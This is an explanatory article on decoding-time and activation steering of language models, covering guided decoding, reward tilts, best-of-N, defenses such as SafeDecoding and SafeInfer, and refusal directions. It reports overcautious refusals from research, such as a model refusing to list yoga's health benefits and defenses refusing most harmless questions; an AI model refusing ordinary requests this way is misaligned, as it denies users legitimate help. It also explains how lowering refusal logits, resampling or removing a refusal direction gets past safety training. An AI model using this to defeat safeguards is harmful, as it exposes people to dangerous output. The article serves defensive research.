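# Decoding-Time Steering of Language Models in Attack and Defense

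## What is decoding-time steering?

Decoding-time steering changes what a trained language model writes without retraining it. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its predictions. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and acts during decoding, when the model turns its predicted probabilities into text step by step. Developers use it to make replies more polite, code more correct, or summaries closer to what readers like. It can also make a model refuse dangerous requests more or less often, using largely the same operations for both.

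### From scores to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats, with new logits each time, until the program draws a special end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

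Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens: "hot", with a logit of 2, "good", with 1, and "cold", with 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives "hot" a probability of 66.5%, "good" 24.5% and "cold" 9.0%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

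Several settings change the lottery before the draw. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and favors the leading token, and a high one evens out the odds:

| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| good | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
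| cold | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales what remains. With p at 0.9, it discards "cold" because "hot" and "good" together reach 91.0%. Rescaling raises their probabilities to 73.1% and 26.9%. Such settings are a compromise between greedy decoding and sampling from the unmodified probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for generating text, explains that greedy decoding tends to fall into repetitive loops, while unmodified sampling picks too many very unlikely tokens and can become incoherent.

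### Where to intervene

You can change a model's output without changing its weights by adjusting the token scores, choosing among finished samples, or editing the activations from which the model computes its scores.

One simple way to change a token's score is to add a number to it. In the soup example, adding 2 to the logit of "cold" raises its probability from 9.0% to 42.2%, level with "hot". Many commercial services let programmers do this through a "logit bias" for chosen tokens or a list of banned ones. In guided decoding, which is more elaborate, the adjustment comes from a second signal, such as another model, a classifier or a reward model (a model that rates how good a reply is). The adjustment need not happen at every step. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened only where the model was unsure which token should come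 next, and found the best balance between effect and efficiency when they steered 20% to 80% of tokens. With strong base models, steering 20% of tokens was enough to match or beat versions that had gone through heavy further training.

Choosing among finished samples doesn't require access to the language model's next-token scores. In best-of-N, a program draws N complete replies to the same prompt, has a scoring model rate them and keeps the top one. Another method of this kind uses a filter to discard unacceptable replies and draws again.

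Activation steering changes a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute between reading the text and producing logits. While the model generates, the method adds or removes a steering vector, which is another list of numbers, and a single coefficient usually sets the strength. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add vectors just before the final layer, which produces the logits, and search for vectors that raise a reward on the given prompt.

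Decoding-time steering differs from rewriting the prompt, which changes only the text the model reads, not how it computes token scores or samples from them. It also differs from fine-tuning, which requires a training run and changes the weights, affecting every later use of that copy of the model. A developer can turn steering on or off for each request and adjust its strength.

That convenience does not make steering more reliable than prompting. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering with plain prompting on tasks such as following format rules and using software tools. On three models, prompting beat every steering method it reported, both at following instructions and at carrying a tool-use task through its next turn. First-turn results alone could mislead. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method chose correctly between using a tool, asking a question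 and declining 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for prompting, but it succeeded in the follow-up only 16.25% of the time, compared with 24.5%.

Steering that is too strong also spoils the text, so researchers need to measure how far it moves a model from its original behavior. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by averaging, over the steered model's outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and adding 2 to the logit of "cold" gives about 0.39. The length of a steering vector is a poor substitute because, as Entesari and colleagues point out, two vectors of equal length can shift the token probabilities by very different amounts.

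### What safety training leaves behind

After its first training on text, a language model continues whatever it reads, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further on human judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between replies, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its replies get higher rewards. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for a poison, the training shifts probability from the recipe to the refusal.

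Most implementations limit how much probability the training shifts by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the earlier model. This is meant to keep the language model from drifting into nonsense that the reward model scores highly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best possible result of such training is the original model with each reply's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled, an operation known as a tilt. For any finite reward, the exponential may be tiny but is never zero, so a reply that was possible before the training stays possible after it.

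Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request half the time and refuses half the time, and refusing earns a reward that is higher by 5 times the penalty's weight. After ideal training, the model still complies in about 0.7% of draws. If the gap is 10 times the penalty's weight, it complies in about 0.005%. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply and loses its variety. The penalty that keeps the model fluent therefore also preserves a small chance that it will comply.

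Real training only approximates this ideal and can make some replies much less likely than the formula implies. But the softmax gives any token with a finite logit a probability above zero. An exact zero comes from decoding, when top-p sampling or a ban excludes a token.

Experiments support the view that refusal is a matter of probability. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the 20 tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation is noise from the hardware and the automated judge, which is why the share is not zero under greedy decoding.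 Verdicts varied most in gray areas. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed for 89% of the 112 requests touching on copyright, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the largest systems.

Sampling more replies to the same request makes any remaining harmful answers easier to find. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to the older model Llama 2 and used a second language model to judge the replies. The judge found no harmful answers with one reply per request, but with a hundred replies per request it found at least one for half of the requests. They interpret this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", but warn that picking from many replies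 also gives an imperfect judge more chances to label a harmless reply as harmful.

Likewise, a refusal remains possible after an attack has made a harmful reply the most likely one. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token probabilities of models under attack and found that the openings of refusals, such as "Sorry", were still among the top candidates for the next token. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it will be a refusal, so a defender who raises the probability of those openings can often make the model refuse.

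### Who can touch what

Here, an attacker is anyone who tries to get an answer the model was trained to withhold, and a defender tries to prevent this while still serving everyone else. What each can do depends on which parts of the system they can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that companies give outside testers into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds partial access to the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model. These levels describe the access of attackers and defenders equally well.

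Most chatbot users control only the prompt. They cannot change the logits, but they can ask again and keep the answer they like best, which is a crude form of best-of-N. Programmers who connect their own software to a model often control some of the decoding too, such as the temperature, top-p, and perhaps a bias on certain tokens.

The provider, the organization that runs the model and serves its outputs, decides how far those controls go. Welleck and colleagues observe that providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities for practical and security reasons. One security concern, which Charnock and colleagues describe, is that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. The provider itself can intervene anywhere, from the prompt to the weights.

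Anyone who holds a model's weights can also steer its decoding. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. A person with a copy has the same control over it as a provider has over its own system, without having to go through anyone else.

### Two error rates

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a safety-trained model produce what it learned to refuse. Researchers usually report the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as harmful and on how many tries each request gets. Nguyen and colleagues measured a rate of 96.0% for one type of attack when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. They also read a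 sample of 50 replies themselves and found that 31 only repeated the request.

Attack success rates don't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models against attackers who controlled only the prompt. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on disguised ones, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Those three may be more robust, or they may be reacting to the look of a jailbreak regardless of its content, in which case they would also refuse harmless requests that look similar.

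Defenses are therefore also measured by their false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", since its attack success rate is zero, but its false refusal rate is 100%. A defender has to keep both rates low, whereas an attacker cares only about the attack success rate. Yet both can use the same operation, with the defender adding to the logit of "Sorry" and the attacker subtracting from it, which raises the question of whether either side has an advantage.

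## How do guided decoding and classifier-guided sampling work?

Guided decoding adds a second signal, or guide, to a model's own predictions. One of the clearest examples comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a separate classifier to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen category, such as dogs. They trained the classifier on noisy images so that it could recognize a dog in a half-finished picture. At each step, they shifted the picture slightly in the direction that most raised the classifier's confidence that it showed a dog.

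### The rule for images

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a category is proportional to the probability of the image times the probability of the category given the image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient of a log-probability is the direction in which a small change raises that probability fastest, and for images researchers call it the score function. The rule for guidance is then:

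score of the image given the category = score of the image + s × gradient of log p(category | image)

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. Bayes' rule sets the weight s to 1. A larger s acts like raising the classifier's probability to the power s, which favors images the classifier labels with high confidence. Dhariwal and Nichol used s to trade variety for quality, and their model matched a leading image generator of the time in as few as 25 steps per image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also describes a noticeable loss of diversity at larger s.

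*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) compares following a classifier's gradient to an adversarial attack, in which someone calculates a change to an image that fools a classifier. Steering might raise the classifier's score without making the image look any more like a dog. Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the guidance weight about tenfold without getting such images, but the same problem could arise with any guide that is only a model of the desired property.

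### From pixels to tokens

A program can't shift one word slightly toward another, so it can't follow a gradient through text in the same way. But the next token comes from a finite list, and a classifier can rate every candidate on it. Bayes' rule then gives:

log p(token | text, property) = log p(token | text) + log p(property | text + token) + constant

The constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. The language model supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second.

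The classifier has to score unfinished text, and a fragment such as "The soup is" doesn't show whether the finished reply will be polite. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from the opening of a text whether the finished text would have a desired property. They cut each training text after every token and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. During generation, their program takes the language model's 200 most probable next tokens and uses the classifier to estimate the probability that each resulting fragment will lead to a text with the property. It multiplies this by the language model's probability for the token, then rescales the results to sum to one.

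Prediction matters when a property depends on words that come later. In one test, models had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had the right meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. In one line, the guided model wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which left the tenth for the rhyming word "clear". Over 154 opening lines, the unsteered model, GPT-2 Medium, never met all three conditions. A fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time and the guided model 44%. Both scored 0.44 on grammar, compared with 0.52 for the original model.

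The rule would be exact if the classifier were perfect and rated the whole vocabulary. Yang and Klein's classifier was imperfect and rated only part of the vocabulary, and they warn that their method can't guarantee the property. Because the method needs only the language model's output logits, they could swap in another model with the same vocabulary without retraining the classifier.

For example, suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. The classifier predicts a 90% chance that the finished reply will be safe if it opens with a refusal, and about a 12% chance otherwise. The first probability is 7.39 times the second, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 7.39 gives 7.39 to 4, which raises the chance of a refusal from 20% to about 65%.

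Doubling the guide's weight raises the probability of refusal to 93%, halving the weight gives 40%, and reversing its sign gives 3%. The same guide has much less effect when refusal is already unlikely. A log-ratio of 2 raises the probability from 1% to only 7%, because guidance adds a fixed amount to the log-odds regardless of their starting value.

### Two models in place of a classifier

Bayes' rule also lets two generative models replace the classifier. If one model generates text with a property and another generates text in general, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a passage shows how strongly it suggests the property. The difference between their log-probabilities can therefore serve as the classifier's term. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* applies this idea to images by mixing predictions made with and without category labels.

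*GeDi* (2020) does something similar with language models that write in a stated class, such as polite or rude. It compares how probable the text so far would be in each class and uses Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a class probability. Over a long passage, even slight differences per token would multiply and push the class probability close to 0% or 100%. GeDi prevents this by raising the probability of a passage of T tokens to the power α/T, where α is an adjustable number. This adjusts for the passage's length, but the result no longer strictly follows Bayes' rule.

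DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, works directly on logits. It uses a small "expert" model trained on wanted text and a small "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text:

steered logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

After the softmax, this multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and rescales. If the expert gives "Sorry" 7.39 times the probability that the anti-expert does, and both give the alternatives the same probabilities, then α = 1 adds 2 to the log-odds of "Sorry", as the classifier did in the refusal example. DExperts compares the two models' next-token probabilities and, unlike FUDGE, does not separately predict whether the finished reply will have the desired attribute.

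Proxy tuning uses the same sum to transfer the effects of training from a small model to a large one. It subtracts the logits of the small model before tuning (the anti-expert) from those of the same model after tuning (the expert), then adds the difference to the large model's logits to imitate tuning the large model. *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) describes a wider family of methods in which a small aligned model guides generation in this way. Proxy tuning requires models that share a vocabulary and access to the large model's logits. The small model's errors can also carry over, since the difference reflects what tuning changed in a weaker system.

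### The tilt

A reward model can guide decoding too. The goal is the same as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β is the penalty's weight. The best steered distribution is therefore the tilt that Korbak and colleagues derived for training:

steered p(reply) = original p(reply) × exp(reward / β) / Z

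Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give a full proof in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, based on an identity. For any distribution q over replies, its average reward minus β times its divergence from the original model equals β log Z minus β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. Because β log Z is the same for every q and divergence is never negative, the best q is the one with zero divergence from the tilted distribution, which is the tilted distribution itself.

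In principle, decoding can therefore reach the same distribution as training. Bayes' rule is the special case where the reward is the log-probability of the property and β is 1.

The formula applies to whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. To apply it exactly, a program would have to average exp(reward / β) over every way the model might finish the reply after each candidate token. There are far too many possible endings, so practical methods replace that average with something that takes less computation.

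### Scoring unfinished replies

Controlled Decoding, a 2023 method by Mudgal and colleagues, uses a prefix scorer. According to *TreeBoN* (2024), it trains a value function from the reward model to score individual tokens. The value of a fragment is the average reward of the replies that the unsteered model would produce from it. The program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the exponential of its weighted value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

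Even a perfect prefix scorer only approximates the exact tilt, because exponentiating an average differs from averaging exponentials. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. One always leads to a reward of 0.5, and the other leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their expected rewards are equal, so Controlled Decoding leaves them equally likely. With β at 0.25, the exact tilt gives the second token a probability of 79%, because it also steers the later tokens, which makes the reward of 1 much more likely. The prefix scorer's values are based on the model continuing unsteered.

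ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", uses a cruder score. It appends each of the K most probable next tokens to the text, scores each result with a reward model and picks the token with the highest weighted sum of probability and reward. Chittepu and colleagues write the general rule for such methods with the log-probability in the sum, so the chosen token is the most probable one under a tilt. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGS as adding the reward to the probability itself, which only resembles a tilt.

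The larger problem with ARGS is that its reward model was trained on complete answers. Suppose someone asks whether they can clean with bleach and ammonia together, and the reply so far reads "Bleach is safe to use". The language model might continue with good advice, such as "on its own, but never with ammonia". But the reward model scores the fragment as if the reply ended there, and so treats it as dangerous reassurance. It can just as easily give a high score to a fragment that sounds responsible but leads to something harmful.

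Partial ARGS, or PARGS, trains its reward model on fragments of answers but assumes that each fragment deserves the same preference label as the full answer, so a good opening to a bad answer counts as bad. FUDGE also copies labels onto fragments, but its classifier learns a probability. If half the answers with a given opening turn out well, the classifier learns to predict 50%, which is correct. PARGS learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, where this averaging is less straightforward.

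Chittepu and colleagues compared these methods on 1,024 prompts with two 3-billion-parameter models. On the Llama model, one pair of automated raters rated every token-by-token method less helpful and less harmful than the unsteered model, with a version of Controlled Decoding the least harmful. When GPT-4o-mini was the rater, that version was clearly the strongest of the group, while ARGS and PARGS still did poorly on helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method scores partial responses.

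A compromise is to score larger pieces of text. Cascade Reward Sampling generates short segments that are complete in meaning and keeps or redraws each one based on its reward. *TreeBoN* points out that this assumes a segment with a high reward tends to lead to a complete reply with a high reward.

### Choosing among whole replies

Best-of-N avoids fragments because the reward model scores only finished replies. It is also a tilt, but the score in the exponent depends on a reply's rank among the alternatives, not on the size of its reward. A reply is chosen if it comes up in one of the N draws and beats the other N − 1. If a share F of the model's possible replies have a lower reward, and there are no ties, the reply's probability changes from p to N × p × F^(N−1), which is a tilt by (N − 1) × log F. Doubling every reward would change nothing, because the ranking would stay the same.

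The same expression shows how far best-of-N moves the model. The KL divergence is the average, over the winners, of log N + (N − 1) × log F. The average of log F over the winners is −1/N, which gives:

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 0.64 for 4 draws, 1.84 for 16 and 3.62 for 100. Doubling the number of draws never adds more than about 0.69. If replies can tie in reward, the formula gives an upper limit. In the refusal example, suppose the reward model gives every refusal the same high score and every other reply the same low score. Drawing five replies then raises the chance of a refusal from 20% to 67%, about as much as the guide did. The divergence is 0.52, under the limit of 0.81.

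Best-of-N can't make any reply more than N times as likely as it was before. If the model refuses once in a thousand draws, best-of-16 raises the refusal rate to at most 1.6%. Strong guidance on the first token could raise it much further.

The methods also differ in what they add to the work of generating a reply:

| Method | Score in the exponent | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Log-probability of the property | A small classifier rates 200 candidates per token |
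| DExperts, proxy tuning | Difference between two models' log-probabilities | Two small language models run at every token |
| Controlled Decoding | Expected reward of the finished reply | A prefix scorer rates the candidates at every token |
| ARGS | Reward of the unfinished reply | A reward model rates K candidates per token |
| Best-of-N | (N − 1) × log of the share of replies it beats | The model writes N replies and a reward model rates them all |

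A prefix scorer can score all the candidates in one pass instead of running separately for each. Chittepu and colleagues built theirs like a language model, so it outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary.

### SafeDecoding and its successor

SafeDecoding, the 2024 defense by Xu and colleagues, applied these ideas to jailbreaks. The defender first makes a safer copy of the model, which serves as the expert. To do this, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, let the model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They then fine-tuned the copy on those refusals, training only a small set of additional weights to save compute.

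When a request arrives, both models predict the next token. The program compares their rankings and goes down both lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Only those shared tokens remain eligible. This is meant to keep the original model's fluency while letting the expert's refusals in. The program then gives each eligible token a new value:

new value = original probability + 3 × (expert probability − original probability)

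Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the expert gives them 10% and 90%. "Sorry" gets 0.2 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.3 and "Sure" gets 0.8 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.3, so "Sorry" has the higher score. On a harmless request, the two models mostly agree, so the difference between their probabilities is close to zero and the scores change little. The program does this only for the first two tokens, then uses the original model alone for the rest.

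SafeDecoding sums probabilities, not logits, so it isn't a tilt. Unlike a tilt, it can rule out a token by pushing its value below zero. It also has little effect on a token to which both models assign low probability, even if the expert's probability is ten times the other model's, whereas a tilt would depend on that ratio.

Xu and colleagues tried six types of jailbreak on Vicuna, an open chatbot with weak safety training. Attack success rates fell from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. On Llama 2, which was already harder to attack, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

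The reported attack success rates make SafeDecoding look more effective than it is. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, and SafeDecoding works by inserting such phrases. In 31 of 250 replies, the model refused and then complied, which this count would miss. Their other measure, for which GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of whole replies from 1 to 5, is more convincing. SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's average rating from between 3.6 and 4.9, depending on the attack, to between 1.1 and 1.4.

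SafeDecoding also made the model less useful to harmless users than its MT-Bench scores suggested. In *SAFEINFER*, a 2025 successor, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues tested Llama 2 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. They report an excessive refusal rate of 17.8% for the plain model and 80.3% with SafeDecoding. Their definition of the rate is muddled, since it refers to counting full compliance as refusal, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the gap is consistent with SafeDecoding's design, because an expert trained only on refusals could easily learn to refuse anything that resembles its training examples, and MT-Bench contains few such questions.

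SafeInfer reverses the roles by training a copy of the model to be harmful and steering away from it. It first adds a steering vector to the original model's activations. For each candidate token, it then takes the higher of the probabilities given by the steered model and the harmful copy, rescales it, and subtracts nearly all of that value from the steered model's probability. Tokens that the harmful copy favors lose the most probability. The rate of excessive refusals on XSTest was 20.1%, close to the plain model's.

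Across six sets of harmful questions, SafeInfer reduced attack success rates on Llama 2 from 12–49% to 1–6%, compared with 3–9% for SafeDecoding. On Mistral 7B, attack success rates with SafeInfer were still 22–48%. Banerjee and colleagues also used the question set with the lowest Llama 2 rate to build the defense, so that result is weaker evidence than the others.

### What changed in 2026

SafeDecoding acts on the opening of a reply and relies on the rest staying safe. Einbinder and colleagues instead track the risk of the whole reply at every token. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's activations, to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be safe. Their "value-filtered decoding" uses a threshold instead of the tilt. It draws candidate tokens from the original model and accepts the first one whose estimate is at or above the threshold.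 If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

A threshold is meant to leave safe replies alone, whereas a tilt changes the probabilities at every step, even when the model was about to give a harmless answer. For a threshold c and perfect estimates, Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on needless interventions that works out to c/(1 − c) times the ratio of unsafe to safe replies the model gives without steering.

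To see why, take a threshold of 0.2. When a reply first falls below it, the chance of a safe ending is less than one in five. The filter therefore catches more than four unsafe replies, on average, for every safe one it disturbs, so the number of unsafe replies limits how many safe ones it can disturb. On a dataset where 84% of unsteered replies were harmless, the filter could disturb at most 4.8% of the safe replies at that threshold, and at most 19% at a threshold of 0.5. The proof does not hold when the estimates contain errors, as real ones do, so Einbinder and colleagues also give a way to set the threshold from a sample of replies known to be safe.

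They tested the filter on three models and three datasets. At a given level of safety, replies stayed closer to the original model's with the filter than with ARGS, Controlled Decoding or Cascade Reward Sampling, and were comparably helpful, sometimes more so. The filter checks a batch of candidates at each token, and it used a similar amount of computation to the other steering methods.

In a further test they added random noise to the safety estimates, and the filter produced more harmless replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one dataset, 76% of unsteered replies were harmless. Without noise, the filter raised this to 93.5% and Controlled Decoding raised it to 79.5%. But Controlled Decoding ran at the lowest weight they had tried, 0.2. Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, that weight can raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most 22%, which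 limits both how much the estimates can help and how much noise can hurt. At the highest noise level, Controlled Decoding was still at 79.5%, while the filter had dropped to 87.5%.

The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied the safety labels for training the probe and then judged the results. The tests also used standard safety datasets, not attacks designed to fool the probe.

Chittepu and colleagues deal with a different problem, which is how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Most guided decoding follows a single score, so developers choose the balance by hand. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation, uses one model to rate helpfulness and another to rate harm:

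combined score = reward − λ × cost

λ is the weight given to harm in the combined score. The developer sets a limit on the average harm score, and a short search finds the lowest λ that meets it. The search is easy because raising λ never increases the average harm score under the tilted distribution. Chittepu and colleagues ran the search once, with 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts, and then used the combined score in existing decoders. The method requires a second rating model in addition to the usual one. With best-of-20, the language model still writes about 20 tokens for each one that the user sees.

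With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-20, the penalty weight λ needed to meet the cost limit rose steeply as the limit tightened. The cost model's scale is arbitrary, with lower scores being safer, and the average score without a penalty was −3.5. A limit of −4 required a λ of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17.4. No λ could reach −5, because best-of-N can only choose among replies the model already writes, and at some point none of them is safer.

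Chittepu and colleagues' theory describes the exponential tilt over whole replies. They apply it directly to best-of-N, but that method tilts by rank, so the match isn't exact. In practice, the average harm score stayed within every achievable limit, usually by a small margin. For token-by-token methods, they call the harm penalty a heuristic. In both cases the limit applies to the average, so a model can meet it even if a few replies are very harmful.

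Best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods on the Llama model, according to two rating models from the group that built the training dataset. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost the same whether λ was 0, the calibrated value or a higher value. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two rating models. Another possible explanation is that the combined score captures distinctions that matter mainly to models trained on similar data. Both GPT-4o-mini and the two rating models rated Safe RLHF, which trains the same trade-off into the weights, above every decoding method.

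## How does activation steering work, and is it the same operation?

Guided decoding corrects a model's logits after the model has computed them. Activation steering intervenes earlier, by changing the model's activations. A defender can change them so that the rest of the computation gives "Sorry" a higher logit, rather than raising that logit directly.

### Adding a vector

For every token in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. The list begins as a stored code for the token. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. The attention part of a layer also uses the lists of earlier tokens, which is how "soup" can affect the word that follows "The soup is". After the last layer, the model rescales the latest token's list to a standard size and converts it into logits. Because layers add to the stream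 rather than replace it, numbers that a program inserts halfway through remain to the end unless later layers cancel them.

The basic operation is a single addition:

h becomes h + α × v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

The most common way to find v is to run the model on examples that have some property and on examples that lack it, recording h at the same layer each time. The average h for examples without the property is then subtracted from the average for examples with it. If the averages were (3, 1, 0) for cheerful texts and (1, 1, 2) for ordinary ones, v would be (2, 0, −2). The middle number is the same in both groups, so adding v doesn't change it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used 500 texts per group and tried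 layers at different depths. Vectors from middle and late layers favored words related to the property, while those from early layers gave more erratic results.

Another way to extract a vector is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) describes defenses that use it to get a cleaner refusal vector, on the assumption that the plain difference mixes several reasons for refusing.

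### The refusal direction

The best-known vector of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the researchers took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed their refusal of harmful ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

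The finding is strong because the effect holds in both directions. The removal result shows that the models' own refusals depend on the vector. If only the addition had worked, the vector might have been a disturbance that happens to produce refusals.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal in every model tested. Each family forms a cone, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal, as long as none has a negative weight. The cones had up to five dimensions.

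Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes, to answer an incomplete question, or to pretend to have a body. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. As the steering strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at similar rates. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

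The cones and the 11 directions therefore limit the original finding rather than overturn it. Many directions lead to refusal, but a defender who adds one of them at the same strength for every request still can't lower the attack success rate without raising the false refusal rate. To do better, the defender has to vary the strength with the request.

The activations contain the information needed for that. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes experiments that found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. Under a jailbreak, a model may fail to refuse even though the request's harmfulness is still represented in its activations.

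### Steering only the requests that need it

Bruce Lee and colleagues developed conditional activation steering (CAST). According to Sheng and colleagues, CAST compares a prompt's activations with a stored reference for malicious prompts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector at full strength; otherwise it adds nothing.

CAST therefore depends on its condition, which can wrongly flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues found that three models using CAST got every problem wrong in two mathematics benchmarks, and they suspect that the condition misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that CAST missed many jailbreaks. They argue that its condition separates plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks imitate harmless requests.

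AdaSteer replaces the on-off test with a steering strength that varies by request, based on two measurements. For the first, Zhao and colleagues used only harmful requests and subtracted the average activation of those the model answered from the average of those it refused, which gave them a "rejection direction". The further a jailbreak lay from the refusing end of this direction, the more strongly they had to steer to get a refusal, and the relationship was close to a straight line. They fitted that line and used it to calculate the strength for a new request from its position.

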